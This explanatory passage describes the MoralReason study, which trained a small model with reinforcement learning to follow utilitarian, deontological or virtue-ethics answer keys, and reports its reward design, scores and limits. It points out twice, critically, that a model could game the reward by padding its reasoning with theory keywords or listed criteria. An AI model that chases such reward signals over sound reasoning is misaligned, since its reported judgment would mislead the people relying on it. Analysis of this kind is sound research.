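Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to moral questions if they first decide what counts as a right answer. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to follow one of three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their results, deontology by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics by what they show about a person's character. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the answer key by reasoning through each dilemma according to each theory.

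The theories sometimes require opposite answers. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The correct answer is to kill him under the utilitarian key and to refuse under the other two. A program can check whether the model's choice matches the key, but that answer counts as right only because the developer chose that theory.

The reward was +3 for the choice that matched the theory, −1 for the other choice and −3 for an unclear answer. The model also earned 0.3 for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2. An and Du capped this bonus so that a response with the wrong choice could never score more than one with the right choice. But GRPO compares responses within a group, here of four. If all four made the same choice, their rewards could differ only through the keywords, and training would favour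 the response that used more of the theory's vocabulary, whether or not its reasoning was better.

An and Du trained the models on 119 dilemmas and tested them on 50 new ones. They scored how well each model's choices fit each of the three theories relative to the others, so the three scores add up to 1. Training on utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training on deontology raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics didn't raise the virtue ethics score above its starting value of 0.586. The researchers picked the best version of each model by its score on the same 50 dilemmas, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

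The experiment shows that a small model can learn to apply an ethical theory to dilemmas it hasn't seen, but not that its ethical judgment improved, because the same method produced both a utilitarian model and a deontological one, and their judgments conflict. An and Du didn't measure whether the trained models found mistakes in their own reasoning. A useful test would be to give such a model a sound argument and one that misapplies its theory, and check whether it rejects only the flawed one.

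Expert criteria could provide a reward that doesn't depend on a single theory. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) suggests that MoReBench's criteria suit RLVR because they allow detailed scoring of the reasoning as well as the answer. But as with Cohere's checklists, the reward would cover only what someone had listed. A model might also learn to mention every item without working out which ones should decide the case.
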